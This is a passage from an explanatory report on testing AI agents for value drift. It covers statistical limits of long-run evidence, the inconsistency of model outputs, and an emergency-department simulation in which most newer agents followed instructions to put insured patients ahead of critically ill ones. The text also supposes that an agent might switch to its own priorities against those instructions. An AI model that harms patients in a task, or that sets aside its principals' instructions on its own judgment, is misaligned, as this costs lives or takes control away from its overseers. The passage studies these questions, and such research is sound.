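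### From test runs to centuries

Most of these experiments cover hours of work, and the longest record covers a year. Even a perfect record in such tests is weak evidence about very long periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases didn't drift in any of 240 runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. At that rate, an agent would have a 50% chance of failing at least once in 56 runs. Researchers would need about three million runs without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million.

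The models were also general-purpose assistants, which companies train to follow many different customers' instructions. An institution that wanted to preserve one set of values could train its AI for that purpose, test it much more rigorously and accept slower work. Its AI might do far better than the agents in these experiments, though over the centuries it would also face more sophisticated pressure than the few emails from pension funds that the agents received.

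Researchers have to infer a model's values from its behaviour, which can vary for other reasons. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that went with a message. For more than half of the messages, the answers differed across five identical attempts, though both models were highly consistent on mathematics. Answers to moral questions might vary in the same way, although picking an emoji is a poor test of moral conviction. A model that seems to have changed its values may also only be responding to a different setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared nine models on 11 traits, such as anger and fear, and found that no single ranking of the models held across five kinds of use.

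Testers also have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). Menon and colleagues' second experiment shows why this is difficult. They had agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency department and told them to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from the administration urged them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, although every critically ill patient had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that switched to putting the sickest first would have received a high drift score, even if the hospital's founders would have welcomed the change.
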